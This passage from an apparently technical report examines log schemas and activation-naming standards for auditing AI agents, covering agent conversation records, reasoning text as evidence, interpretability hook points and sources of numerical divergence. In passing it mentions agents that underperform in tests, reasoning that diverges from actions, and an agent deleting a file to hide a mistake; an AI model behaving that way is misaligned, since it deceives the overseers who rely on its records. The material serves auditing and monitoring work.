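Researchers and engineers have also proposed more specific schemas. The most detailed one for agents is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. In the draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a common format into which developers can translate different agents' logs. They hope that "structured, comparable conversation records" will help people detect unauthorised tool calls, mismatches between reasoning and action, and agents that perform worse in tests than in normal use. The format also includes digital signatures, which make later tampering detectable.

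A record covers one session and must name the model and its provider. It then lists entries of five types:

| Entry | Compulsory fields | Some optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Message | `type` (user or assistant) | `content`, `timestamp`, `model-id` |
| Tool call | `type`, `name`, `input` | `call-id`, `timestamp` |
| Tool result | `type`, `output` | `call-id`, `status`, `is-error` |
| Reasoning | `type`, `content` | `encrypted`, `subject` |
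| System event | `type`, `event-type` | `data`, `timestamp` |

The short list of required fields makes the format easy to adopt, since an agent that never recorded times can still produce a valid file. But an auditor may need some of the optional fields. Without `call-id`, it can be unclear which result belongs to which call. If `timestamp` is missing, an auditor can see the order of entries but not whether a person had time to intervene between them.

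The format also keeps each agent's own tool names and argument structures, and lets developers add any further fields they like. Birkholz and colleagues give "Edit" and "apply_patch" as examples of tool names, and both sound like tools for changing files. A count of "Edit" calls would miss the same action in an agent that uses "apply_patch". To compare how often two agents changed files, an auditor would first need a table of equivalent tool names. Compiling one by reading what each tool does is tedious but feasible.

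The two other proposals log different units. The January 2026 paper on audit trails covers events in a model's development and governance. The Decision Trace Schema of April 2026 covers decisions in real-time risk systems, and its scan of more than 25 formats singled out the OPA Decision Log. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a program that checks a request against written rules and returns a result such as "allow" or "deny".

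Suppose a company's agent approves a refund of €900 (an invented case). The three proposals would make different parts of the story comparable:

| Proposal | What it would record about the refund | What an auditor could compare across companies | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | the customer's message, the call to the refund tool and the result | sequences of messages and actions | tool names, arguments, whether the reasoning is readable |
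| Audit trails | who released this version of the model, and when | who was responsible for which change | which steps each company treats as events |
| Decision traces | the decision, as evidence that the company can show to those who oversee it | decisions under explicit policies | the policies themselves |

The proposals therefore largely complement each other. An investigator who wants to know why the refund went through may need all three records, plus a shared model version identifier to link them. None of these records would include what the network computed before it requested the refund.

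### Where a decision begins

ISO/IEC describes decisions as discrete choices or actions by the system, such as approving a transaction or triggering an alert. Decisions are easy to identify in a rule-based program like OPA, because it receives an input, applies a rule and returns a result. Tool calls are nearly as easy to identify, since a call either reached the tool or didn't.

A schema has to distinguish a request from an execution, because the model writes text requesting a tool and the surrounding program runs it. If an agent requests ten payments and a human reviewer blocks three, one developer might log ten tool calls and another seven. Both counts would be accurate under the developer's own definition, but an auditor needs the first to see what the model tried to do and the second to see how many payments were made. OpenTelemetry allows both to be kept because it records the `tool_call`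 in a message separately from the `execute_tool` operation.

Inside the model it is much less clear what to record. A tool call consists of tokens, and the model produces a new set of logits for each of them. Software outside the network then picks a token, usually at random with probabilities that depend on the logits. Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance, one that begins a tool call and one that begins a direct answer. If the first token's logit is higher by d, its probability is

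p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. With T = 1, a difference of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of a tool call, and a difference of 4.6 gives 99%. If the tool call happens, the action log looks the same in both cases, although in the first the model might easily have done something else. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the 55% to 88% without any change to the network. OpenTelemetry's temperature attribute is only a recommended one, so a conforming log might not even show this.

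It is also hard to say when the model made the decision. A probe might predict the tool call from the activations while the model is still processing the user's question. A researcher could date the decision to that point, or to the first token of the call. For a payment, a later point might be better, when the model has written the account number, because until then the money could still go to someone else. A schema could use any of these definitions for a typed field called `decision_time`, and the values would differ for the same run.

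A schema could choose one definition of when an event occurs, much as NHTSA chose a threshold for the start of a crash. That would be reasonable for events everyone can observe, such as the first token of a tool call. For a decision located by a probe, the recorded time would depend on the probe's training and threshold as well as on the model, so two developers using the same definition could still get times that are not comparable.

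### Reasoning text as a logged field

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. This "chain of thought" appeals to auditors because it is in ordinary language, seems to explain the action that follows, and can be logged without hook points or probes.

In existing schemas, a model's written reasoning can easily stand in for its internals. A technical specification from ETSI, a European standards organisation, says that operators should monitor the "internal states" of their AI systems. Birkholz and colleagues map this provision to the reasoning entry and token counts in their format. The reasoning entry contains text that the model produced, and the token counts measure how much text there was, so neither records an internal state in the sense of an activation.

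Auditors can't assess the reliability of reasoning that isn't available to them. Birkholz and colleagues note that not all agents expose their reasoning, and that some providers encrypt it. Their format therefore allows the compulsory `content` field to be an empty string. One developer might supply 2,000 words of reasoning for an action and another an empty string plus an encrypted block, and both records would be valid. An auditor who searched both for signs of deception would find none in the second, even if the encrypted reasoning contained them.

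Reasoning text has some evidential value when it is available. The model reads its earlier tokens as it produces later ones, so the reasoning can influence the action. It can also reveal a plan that the final answer leaves out. If an agent writes that it will delete a file to hide a mistake and then deletes the file, an investigator has a strong lead that the tool call alone would not have provided.

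Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence, because a motive missing from the text may still have played a part. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent's visible reasoning might diverge from the reasoning that produced its actions, though they don't estimate how often this happens. Casper and colleagues' point about explanations also applies here, since a model can give a plausible account that does not match the process behind its answer. A signature doesn't help, because it can only show that nobody changed the text after signing.

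An auditor with enough access could test whether the reasoning text affected the action by removing or altering part of the text and running the model again several times. If the agent approves the refund just as often without the stated reason, that reason was probably not needed. If the approval rate falls from, say, 90% to 20%, the text probably affected the action, though it may omit other influences.

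An auditor needs the model and its settings as well as the log to run this test, so a `reasoning` field cannot replace access to the system. A schema would be more useful for comparing developers if it recorded whether the reasoning text is complete, summarised, encrypted or absent, and whether anyone has tested its effect on the agent's actions. Auditors could then at least avoid treating an empty field as evidence that nothing went wrong.

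## Naming and typing the place where an activation is measured

Unlike a tool call, which has a name that both the agent and the tool use, a place inside a model has only the name that a programmer gave to a piece of code, and programmers choose different names for the same thing. Many open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) run on Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code. Even there, the list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Meta's LLaMA, so a script that logs layer 5 of one model fails on the other.

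Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, attributes inconsistent names to Hugging Face's preference for flexibility over consistency, but adds that they also reflect differences between architectures. A table of synonyms can fix inconsistent names but can't resolve differences in what two models compute.

### Rebuilding a model or wrapping it

Older versions of TransformerLens avoid the original names by rebuilding every model in one form:

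1. The library contains a single general transformer, with settings for things like the number of layers and the type of normalisation.
2. Conversion code rearranges a downloaded model's weights to fit this transformer.
3. The library runs its own transformer instead of the original code, with hook points at fixed steps of the computation.

TransformerLens reimplements each architecture in its own code, so `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` refers to the same step of the same program in every supported model. This is about as close to a shared definition as a name can get. The drawback is that somebody has to reimplement each new architecture inside the library, and any divergence from Hugging Face's version is "a latent source of bugs", according to the TransformerLens migration guide. The library supported roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out, according to its maintainer, Larson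 (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*.

nnterp and TransformerLens 3 instead keep Hugging Face's code and wrap it with an adapter, which maps one architecture's own module names onto a shared set. (A module is a named part of the program, such as a layer or the attention step inside it.) For GPT-2, nnterp's adapter turns `transformer.h` into `layers`, `attn` into `self_attn` and `transformer.ln_f`, the final normalisation, into `ln_final`. For LLaMA it mainly has to shorten `model.layers` to `layers`. After that, `layers_output[5]` gives the output of layer 5 in either model. nnterp builds on NNsight, a library for reading and changing activations, including on remote machines. TransformerLens 3, released in April 2026, attaches hook points named `hook_in` and `hook_out` to the components of the original model.

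An adapter is less work than a reimplementation, and coverage has grown. Larson counts 48 architectures and 9,000 models for TransformerLens 3. Dumas reports more than 50 model variants for nnterp, but puts the number of architecture families at 16 in the abstract and 21 in the section on validation. The appendix lists 26 model classes, with separate entries for Gemma, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, so the count probably depends on how one defines a family. An auditor should look up the specific model class rather than rely on either total, because access to attention weights, for example, was still unfinished for four of the 26.

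The two projects also test their adapters differently. nnterp runs checks whenever it loads a model:

- Modules return arrays of the expected shape.
- Attention weights add up to 1, if the user has switched on access to them.
- Changing an activation changes the model's output.
- Skipping a layer preserves causality.

Dumas describes these as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. TransformerLens 3 has a test suite that compares each adapter's outputs with those of the original model. A match is good evidence that the wrapper hasn't altered the model, but weaker evidence that the names are right. A hook point passes its input on unchanged, so if a programmer swapped two labels, the outputs would still match.

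Wrapping is easiest for values that pass from one module to another. Attention weights are computed inside a module, so nnterp has to read a variable from within Hugging Face's code, which can stop working if Hugging Face renames the variable. For some architectures, TransformerLens 3 computes attention itself, step by step (TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*), so part of the old reimplementation problem remains.

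### Names and shapes for the main points

A third naming scheme comes from Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. In *Introducing*, Lin (2026) announced the platform's tool interp-engine on 31 August, with 34 standard hook points "across all architectures", from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. The table shows how the three tools name the main points of layer 5.

| Quantity | nnterp | TransformerLens 3 | Older TransformerLens name | interp-engine |
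|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the layer | `layers_input[5]` | `blocks.5.hook_in` | `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` | not in the announcement |
| Attention output | `attentions_output[5]` | `blocks.5.attn.hook_out` | `blocks.5.hook_attn_out` | `attn` (stage not specified) |
| Residual stream between attention and MLP | no accessor of its own | `blocks.5.ln2.hook_in` | `blocks.5.hook_resid_mid` | not in the announcement |
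| MLP output | `mlps_output[5]` | `blocks.5.mlp.hook_out` | `blocks.5.hook_mlp_out` | not in the announcement |
| Residual stream after the layer | `layers_output[5]` | `blocks.5.hook_out` | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `resid_post` |

The nnterp names come from its *Documentation*, which defines a layer's output as the residual stream after the layer. For an ordinary transformer, a script could translate between the first four columns.

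A schema also needs a type for each field. For an activation, the type includes the number format and the shape of the array. In an ordinary transformer, every row of the table has the shape

[batch, tokens, width]

where batch is the number of texts processed together and width is the length of each token's vector. Two conversations of 100 tokens in a model with a width of 4,096 produce an array of 2 × 100 × 4,096 = 819,200 numbers at each point.

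The momentum field in EDM4hep always holds three numbers, but the width of a residual stream varies by model. It is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. A schema can therefore fix only the order of the array's axes and the model setting that determines each axis's length. The relative depth of a given layer number also varies by model. Layer 5 is about halfway through the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, but less than a fifth of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32.

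Checking an activation's shape can catch some naming errors. candle-mi, an interpretability library written in Rust, follows TransformerLens's naming convention, but the two libraries use `blocks.5.mlp.hook_pre` for different activations. In candle-mi's *Hook Point Reference and Intervention Walkthrough*, it is the vector that enters the MLP, which has the same width as the residual stream. In TransformerLens, it is the set of values just before the non-linear step inside an ordinary MLP. In the smallest GPT-2, the first would have 768 entries per token and the second 3,072, so a program that checks for the expected width would reject the wrong one.

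Tools can also order an array's axes differently. The attention step computes a "query" vector for each token and head. TransformerLens stores these vectors in the order [batch, tokens, heads, head size], and candle-mi in the order [batch, heads, tokens, head size]. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads with 64 entries each. If a single text has 12 tokens, both arrays have the shape 1 × 12 × 12 × 64, and a program that checks only the shape can't tell them apart. Storing the axis names with the array would solve this.

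According to Lin, standard measurement points help researchers "compare apples-to-apples" across models. This claim is fair for location, because a researcher can request the residual stream after a layer in 50 models without writing 50 scripts. The claim doesn't extend to the individual entries of the activation array.

### How names fail

The easiest mistake to make from the table is to misread `attn.hook_out`. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the official list of hook names, lists it once as the attention output and again as the "residual stream after attention", whose older name is `hook_resid_mid`. These are different quantities, because the layer adds the attention output to the residual stream.

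Suppose one entry of the residual stream is 3.0 before attention, and the attention output adds 0.5 to give 3.5 (invented numbers). The attention output and the residual stream after attention are arrays of the same shape, so a type check would accept either.

For a standard layer, the code links `hook_attn_out` to `attn.hook_out`, and `hook_resid_mid` to `ln2.hook_in`, the input of the normalisation step before the MLP. So the entry that gives `attn.hook_out` as the attention output is right, and the documentation's other entry is a mistake. A developer who followed the mistaken entry could log the wrong quantity in every layer without seeing an error message.

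In TransformerLens, `hook_attn_out` and `attn.hook_out` don't always refer to the same activation. Some models normalise the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. For these models, an adapter can link `hook_attn_out` to the normalised output, while `attn.hook_out` still refers to the output before normalisation. A schema with a field for "attention output" has to specify which of the two to record.

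A name can also stay the same while the code behind it changes. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return a tensor (an array) instead of a tuple (a list of items, with the array as the first). Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. To see how, consider a script that takes item 0 of a layer's output:

| | Layer returns a tuple | Layer returns a tensor |
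|---|---|---|
| Item 0 is | the whole array, [batch, tokens, width] | the first text only, [tokens, width] |
| With 32 texts of 100 tokens and a width of 4,096 | 32 × 100 × 4,096 | 100 × 4,096 |

The script still runs after the model code is updated, but it can select the wrong values. If its next step selects the last position of the second axis, it used to get the last token of each text and now gets entry 4,096 of every token in the first text. nnterp's tests caught the change on the first day, and its `layers_output` returns the array with either version of the code. A log that recorded only the names of the model and the hook point would look the same before and after the update, so a schema should also require the version of the model code.

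Renaming causes milder problems. The older TransformerLens names still work in version 3 as aliases. Larson expects them to last through all 3.x versions but lists their removal as a candidate change for 4.0. By then, many published records will contain the old names. For example, Neuronpedia has an entry for a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder, which is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sparse combination of learned directions. Its configuration still gives the place of measurement as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, so someone who opens the record in a few years may need a translation table. Larson also notes that TransformerLens 3 no longer processes the weights by default when it loads a model, so the activation values recorded under a given name can differ from those in earlier versions.

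Finally, a hook point can have a name but record no values. Llama and Gemma models have a "gated" MLP, in which one set of values scales another. TransformerLens has hook points for these inner values, but in the default mode only the hook points at the MLP's input and output record anything. The code that sets up model-wide aliases also skips any alias whose target is missing, without a warning (TransformerLens). The alias `hook_embed`, for the vectors at the start of the model, refers to the output of a normalisation step if the model has one there, and otherwise to the plain embeddings. If a field is empty for one developer and full for another, the cause may therefore be a software setting rather than a difference between the systems.

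### Architectures that don't fit the names

The table of names is for models in which each layer adds an attention update and then an MLP update to one residual stream. Several families of models work differently.

The mildest case is a layer that computes attention and the MLP in parallel. In GPT-J, Pythia and some other models, both updates start from the same vector x, and the layer adds them together:

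x → x + (attention update) + (MLP update)

When a layer runs attention and the MLP in parallel, there is no residual stream between the two updates, so `hook_resid_mid` has nothing to refer to. TransformerLens gives these layers a separate type to show that the hook point is absent, which is better than filling the field with a similar activation. A schema could do the same with a value such as "not applicable", distinct from "not recorded".

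In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small network called the router sends each token to a few of them. The output still has the shape [batch, tokens, width], so it fits the MLP row of the table. But two tokens may have gone through different experts, and the output alone doesn't show which. TransformerLens can record the router's scores, while Dumas listed access to them as future work for nnterp. The name `hook_pre` also has a different meaning in TransformerLens's general adapter for these layers, where it refers to the input of the whole group of experts, not to values inside an MLP. A schema could add a field for the chosen experts, although expert 7 in one model has no particular relation to expert 7 in another.

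State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a fixed-size state that they update with each token. TransformerLens gives these layers their own hook names, such as `hook_mixer_out`, and keeps the residual stream names for their input and output. One of the intermediate hook points, on a convolution step, records values while the model processes the prompt but not while it generates an answer token by token. An auditor studying how the model generated its answer would lack those values unless the developer ran the finished text through the model again. Larson calls the support for these models rough and says it needs more work.

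Tools can calculate something like an attention pattern for such models, but they define it differently. For Mamba-2, TransformerLens offers two versions, one of which includes an extra scaling factor for each token. For RWKV, which also keeps a running state, candle-mi derives an "effective attention" by setting negative values to zero and rescaling the rest. If developers logged all of these in a field called `attention_pattern`, along with the real attention weights of ordinary transformers, the records would have the same format but contain different quantities.

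### Four residual streams in DeepSeek V4

The most awkward case for a standard is a model with several residual streams, because it affects the one quantity that every tool in the table can name. DeepSeek V4 has four per token. In the Pro version each is a vector of 7,168 entries, and in the Flash version 4,096, according to Sebastian Raschka. The design goes by the name of manifold-constrained hyper-connections. *Ablate and Rescue*, an analysis of such models, gives the update for one step as

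X′ = H_res X + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X)

Here X is a table with four rows, one per stream. The step works as follows:

1. H_pre combines the four rows into a single vector.
2. F, an attention or MLP step, processes that vector.
3. H_post distributes the result over four rows.
4. H_res mixes the four original rows with each other, and the model adds the result of step 3.

An ordinary transformer has one row, with all three mixing factors equal to 1, which gives the familiar x + F(x).

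Suppose a schema requires a field `resid_pre` with the shape [batch, tokens, width]. Whoever writes the adapter for DeepSeek V4 has to decide what goes in it. To use invented numbers, suppose one entry has the values 2, 0, −1 and 5 in the four streams, and the next step reads the first two streams with weights of 0.5 each.

| Choice | Logged value | What the log loses |
|---|---|---|
| First stream | 2 | the other three streams |
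| Average of the streams | 1.5 | all differences between streams |
| Combination that the next step reads | 1 | anything that only later steps read |
| All four streams | 2, 0, −1, 5 | nothing, but the array has an extra axis and no longer fits the field |

Each of the first three values would pass a check on the name, number format and shape. Two developers could run the same model on the same text, and one could log 2 while the other logs 1.5.

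Measurements suggest that reducing several residual streams to one would lose important information. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that a typical attention or MLP step effectively uses about two of the model's four streams. The dominant stream changes with depth, so an adapter that always logged the first stream would capture the most important one in some layers and a minor one in others. The streams also point in distinct directions, which is a reason not to average them.

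The third choice is closest to what the next step works with, but the mixing weights vary from token to token, so a reader of the log would need them to relate the value to the streams it was mixed from. In DeepSeek V4.1, each step uses weights that the previous step produced (LMSYS, 2026), so the adapter would have to collect them from a different place.

Logging all four streams is safest, since anyone with the mixing weights can calculate the other three values later. Developers still need to agree on the order of the axes. NVIDIA describes DeepSeek V4's array as [batch, tokens, streams, width], while TransformerLens puts the streams first for AltUp, an earlier design with several parallel copies of the residual.

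Two hook names can be aliases in one model but return different arrays in another. TransformerLens's migration guide states that `hook_in` and `hook_resid_pre` return the same array for GPT-2. For AltUp layers, `hook_in` returns the full stack of copies, while `hook_resid_pre` returns only the active one. A script that replaced old hook names with new ones would therefore change what is logged for these layers.

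It is still unclear which part of DeepSeek V4 to compare with the residual stream of a single-stream model. In an ordinary transformer such as GPT-2, the residual stream is both the complete state that passes from layer to layer and the vector that an attention step reads, so one name was enough. In DeepSeek V4, the full stack has the first role and the combined vector has the second. A standard would have to split the field in two or pick one of the roles, and the choice depends on what the auditor wants to learn.

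### Checks that a naming standard could require

Most of these errors can be detected from the recorded values, so a standard could require tests as well as names. Running the tests below on a handful of sample texts would take little compute. Several resemble tests that nnterp and TransformerLens already run.

| Test | Catches, for example | Misses, for example |
|---|---|---|
| The array has the expected named axes and lengths | the tuple error, swapped heads and tokens | attention output in a residual stream field |
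| Residual stream before the layer + attention output = residual stream after attention | attention output in a residual stream field | heads stored in the wrong order |
| Output of layer 5 = input of layer 6 | a miscounted layer in one of the two fields | the same miscount in both |
| Attention weights add up to 1 | scores from before normalisation | weights from the wrong layer |
| Changing the value changes the model's output | a copy that the model never uses | a wrong name for a place that the model does use |
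| The wrapped model gives the same output as the original | mistakes in a reimplementation | any mislabelled hook point |

The tests have to match the architecture. The sum in the second row holds for a standard layer, but if a layer normalises the attention output, the sum must use the normalised output, and DeepSeek V4 needs the four-stream formula. A correct record can fail the test in the fourth row because some models, including DeepSeek V4, let a head assign part of its weight to an "attention sink" that isn't a token. The weights over the actual tokens can then add up to less than 1.

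A standard should therefore define each field by its place in the computation and not only by a name. Defining "attention output" as "the vector that the model adds to the residual stream after attention" rules out most misreadings. Each record would also need the versions of the naming scheme, the adapter and the model code, and a reason for any missing field. The tests should run again after every software update, since a model that passed under one version of Hugging Face's library could fail under the next.

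If a standard made only one internal point compulsory, the residual stream after each layer would be the best candidate. All three naming schemes include it, and it exists in state-space models and parallel layers too. It is also practical to record in very large models. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes recording activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, which the company ran across eight GPUs. Its engineers chose the residual stream after the MLP update because they could copy it there without first assembling pieces from different GPUs. *vLLM-Lens*, whose developers tested it on models with up to a trillion parameters, works only with the residual stream. However, requiring only this point would leave out router scores and attention patterns, which some audits may need.

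### What is missing for closed models

nnterp and TransformerLens can rename a model's parts because anyone can read the code and download the weights. The developers of closed models generally publish neither. An auditor who receives activations from such a model may not know whether it has one residual stream or four, or whether its layers compute attention and the MLP in parallel. A field called `resid_post` then means whatever the developer's engineers took it to mean.

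The developer would have to write the adapter and describe, for each hook point, the step in the computation, the axes, and any place where the architecture departs from the standard. This needn't reveal the weights, but it would disclose parts of the design that companies may want to keep secret.

The auditor could test some of this without the model. If the log contains the residual stream before and after attention as well as the attention output, the auditor can check that the first plus the attention output equals the second. The auditor can also check that one layer's output matches the next layer's input. A developer could also run its logging software on a public model such as GPT-2, for which the auditor can calculate the correct values independently. That would expose a general misunderstanding of the schema, but not a mistake in the adapter for the closed model.

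Records can be consistent and still be mislabelled. If the adapter labels layer 19 as layer 20 at every hook point, all the sums are still correct. To find the mistake, the auditor would need to inspect the code or run tests on the closed model itself.

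## Why the same field can hold different numbers

Suppose two auditors run GPT-2 on the same sentence and record the residual stream after layer 5. One uses version 2 of TransformerLens and the other uses version 3, both with default settings. Their arrays have the same name, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`, and the same axes and data type, but the values differ. Version 2 alters the model's weights while loading them, which changes the activations but not the model's predictions.

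### Weight processing

In GPT-2, every attention or MLP step first normalises the vector it reads from the residual stream. This operation, LayerNorm, has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the entries from each entry.
2. Divide by the root mean square of the result.
3. Multiply each entry by its own learned gain.
4. Add a learned offset to each entry.

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean from a residual stream vector, so that mean has no effect on anything the model computes from the vector. *Further comments*, a file of technical notes in the TransformerLens repository, uses this to justify centring the weights that write to the residual stream, so that every vector in it already has a mean of zero before LayerNorm is applied.

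The vector (3, 1, 2) has a mean of 2, so centring turns it into (1, −1, 0) and reduces its length from √14 ≈ 3.74 to √2 ≈ 1.41. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which is 2 for the first vector and 0 for the second, so it gets (1, −1, 0) from both. It then scales this to (1.22, −1.22, 0), and everything after that is the same.

A probe that reads the logged vector directly is not protected in this way. With weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and no offset, it computes 2 from the raw vector and 0 from the centred one, which gives scores of 0.88 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, only the raw record triggers the alarm, even though both records come from the same model and text.

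Older TransformerLens versions also "folded" the LayerNorm gains and offsets into the weights of the next layer. Without folding, gains of (2, 1, 0.5) turn the normalised vector above into (2.45, −1.22, 0), and a layer that adds up the entries outputs 1.22. With folding, the normalised vector stays at (1.22, −1.22, 0) and the layer has weights (2, 1, 0.5), so it still outputs 1.22. A log of the normalised vector would therefore differ depending on whether the weights were folded.

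Two further steps affect other fields, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module. One centres the logits, so that (5, 3, 1) becomes (2, 0, −2), without changing any token's probability. The other moves a constant from the individual attention heads to the attention layer's total. This second step relies on attention weights adding up to 1, so it would not be safe for a model that assigns part of the weight to an attention sink.

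Many newer models, including Llama, use RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean. Before the gains are applied, RMSNorm turns (3, 1, 2) into (1.39, 0.46, 0.93), but it turns the centred version, (1, −1, 0), into (1.22, −1.22, 0), so centring would change what the model does. According to TransformerLens's reference, users should therefore switch off centring when they fold an RMSNorm.

In TransformerLens version 3, calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing. Users can also switch individual steps on or off, according to the library's migration guide. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the version number alone which values a log contains, so the log has to list the steps that were applied.

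### Rotating and reordering a model

Centring and folding belong to a larger class of function-preserving changes, which alter a model's activations but not its outputs. The simplest example to draw on paper is a rotation. Suppose the residual stream has two entries and holds the state (3, 4), and the next layer reads it with weights (1, 0). The layer gets 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Now turn the state a quarter turn anticlockwise, to (−4, 3), and turn the weights in the same way, to (0, 1). The layer gets −4 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3 again. In general, for any rotation R,

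(Rw) · (Rx) = w · x

so a developer who rotates everything that reads from or writes to the residual stream can leave these results unchanged. Both states have a length of 5, but a log would show 3 in the first entry for one model and −4 for the other.

Normalisation limits which rotations a real model allows. RMSNorm's division allows any rotation, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. *ARO* (2026) uses this to show that one can rotate a whole transformer if its RMSNorm has no gains. But most models have a separate gain for each entry, and Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that such a model normally allows only reorderings of the entries combined with sign flips. The quarter turn is allowed, since it swaps two entries and flips one sign. An eighth of a turn would give (−0.71, 4.95), which mixes the two entries, so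 no separate gains could reproduce the effect of the old ones.

After folding, the normalisation step no longer contains the gains, so any rotation becomes possible. LayerNorm models can also be converted to allow this. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as centring followed by RMSNorm, and moves the centring and the gains into neighbouring layers.

Fewer changes to the values inside an MLP leave the model's output the same, because a non-linear function acts on each value separately. Reordering the units still works. Suppose three hidden units have the values (5, 0, 2) and the output weights are (1, 4, 3). The result is 5 + 0 + 6 = 11. If a developer swaps the first and third units along with their weights, the values become (2, 0, 5) and the weights (3, 4, 1), but the result is still 11. So "unit 1" can hold 5 or 2 in equivalent models. A rotation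 usually changes the result. For example, a function that sets negative values to zero leaves (3, 4) unchanged, but turns the rotated version, (−4, 3), into (0, 3). Rotating that back gives (3, 0) instead of (3, 4).

The next table lists the main cases. The attention rows draw on *GaugeQuant* (2026), *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) and the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025).

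| Place in the model | Changes that preserve the output | What rules out other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | reordering entries, flipping all signs together | subtraction of the mean, separate gains |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | reordering entries, flipping any signs | separate gains |
| Residual stream after folding (and centring, for LayerNorm) | any rotation | does not apply |
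| MLP hidden units | reordering units; in Llama-style gated MLPs, also rescaling one of the two sets of values | the non-linear function |
| Queries and keys | multiplying a head's queries by a number and dividing its keys by it; rotating certain pairs of entries | rotary position embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating those pairs |
| Values within a head | any invertible change, if the output weights undo it | does not apply |

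None of these changes alters the attention patterns, although a developer could also renumber the heads. Doubling the queries and halving the keys also gives the same pattern, but it changes the length of each query vector.

Sweeney tested the rules for the residual stream on real models. Random relabelings that the rules allow changed the logits of seven models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, by at most 0.00013. Flipping signs independently is not allowed in GPT-2 because of its LayerNorm, and doing so produced an error of about 106. But even the allowed changes scrambled any result that named particular entries. In one test, four language models behaved the same after the change, but each model's list of the ten entries with the most influence on its output shared no entries with its list from before. Once Sweeney mapped the entries back, all ten matched.

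The mapping has to include the signs as well as the order. Sweeney took a small add-on that a model had learned for classifying film reviews and moved it to a relabelled copy of the same model. Accuracy was 94.5% in the original model and 94.4% in the copy when the order and signs were both correct. When only the order was correct, accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the same as without the add-on.

This can arise in practice because some developers rotate their models for efficiency. Sweeney cites SliceGPT and QuaRot, two compression methods that fold the gains and then rotate the residual stream, and *GaugeQuant* looks for rotations that make a model easier to compress. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) describes a model with a single RMSNorm gain for all entries, which permits full rotation without folding. A developer could therefore serve a rotated copy to customers while its researchers build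 probes on the original.

### Precision, batches and software

Identical weights can also give different activations in different runs. Computers round each intermediate result, and the common 16-bit formats round coarsely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and so does the sum after adding 0.0027. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

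The order of such sums depends on how the software divides the work, so it can change with the type and number of GPUs and with the batch size (the number of texts processed together). Yuan and colleagues ran four models under twelve combinations of these settings. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, which people often assume makes the output repeatable. Across the twelve runs, the standard deviation of one reasoning model's accuracy on a maths benchmark was 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

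*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares activations between two runs by measuring the distance between their final hidden vectors as a share of the vector's length. Switching between BF16 and FP16, another 16-bit format, produced a gap of about 1.1% in TinyLlama and 2.2% in Qwen2.5-3B. Changing the batch size from 1 to 8 in the same format produced a gap of 1.3%.

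A gap of 1% would rarely matter to a probe on a fixed text. Suppose, for illustration, that the vector has a length of 100, and the error and the probe's weights each have a length of 1. The error can then shift the result before squeezing by at most 1. If the vector has 2,048 entries and the error points in a random direction, the typical shift is only about 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02, so the alarm would change only for texts very close to the threshold. Real rounding errors may not point in random directions, but developers can measure the shift by repeating a few runs.

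Numerical errors are more of a problem when the model generates text. If the top two tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and from that token onwards, activations at the same position in the two runs come from different texts. Du and colleagues found that 49% to 100% of outputs differed between BF16 and FP16, depending on the model and the task.

Summary figures can hide differences between individual results. On 100 maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B got 27 right in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but 19 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Similarly, a monitor might flag the same share of conversations in two runs but not the same conversations.

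*Vosti* (2026) examined vLLM and SGLang, two inference engines (programs that run trained models efficiently). With one attention method, both engines use a length limit for the whole batch to determine whether a certain mask is needed, so a long text can affect how the engine processes a short one in the same batch. SGLang can also use different algorithms for reading a prompt and for generating an answer, so the same token can have slightly different activations in the two phases, even though neither engine has a bug.

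The choice of engine can have larger effects. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines against Hugging Face's Transformers, holding the weights, number format, hardware and batch size constant. One model's scores on a set of maths problems ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%, though the model scored above 73% on every engine except Ollama. Its vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points, which would matter in a safety audit. These figures overstate the problem for activation logs, because part of the difference comes from how engines process logits after the network has finished.

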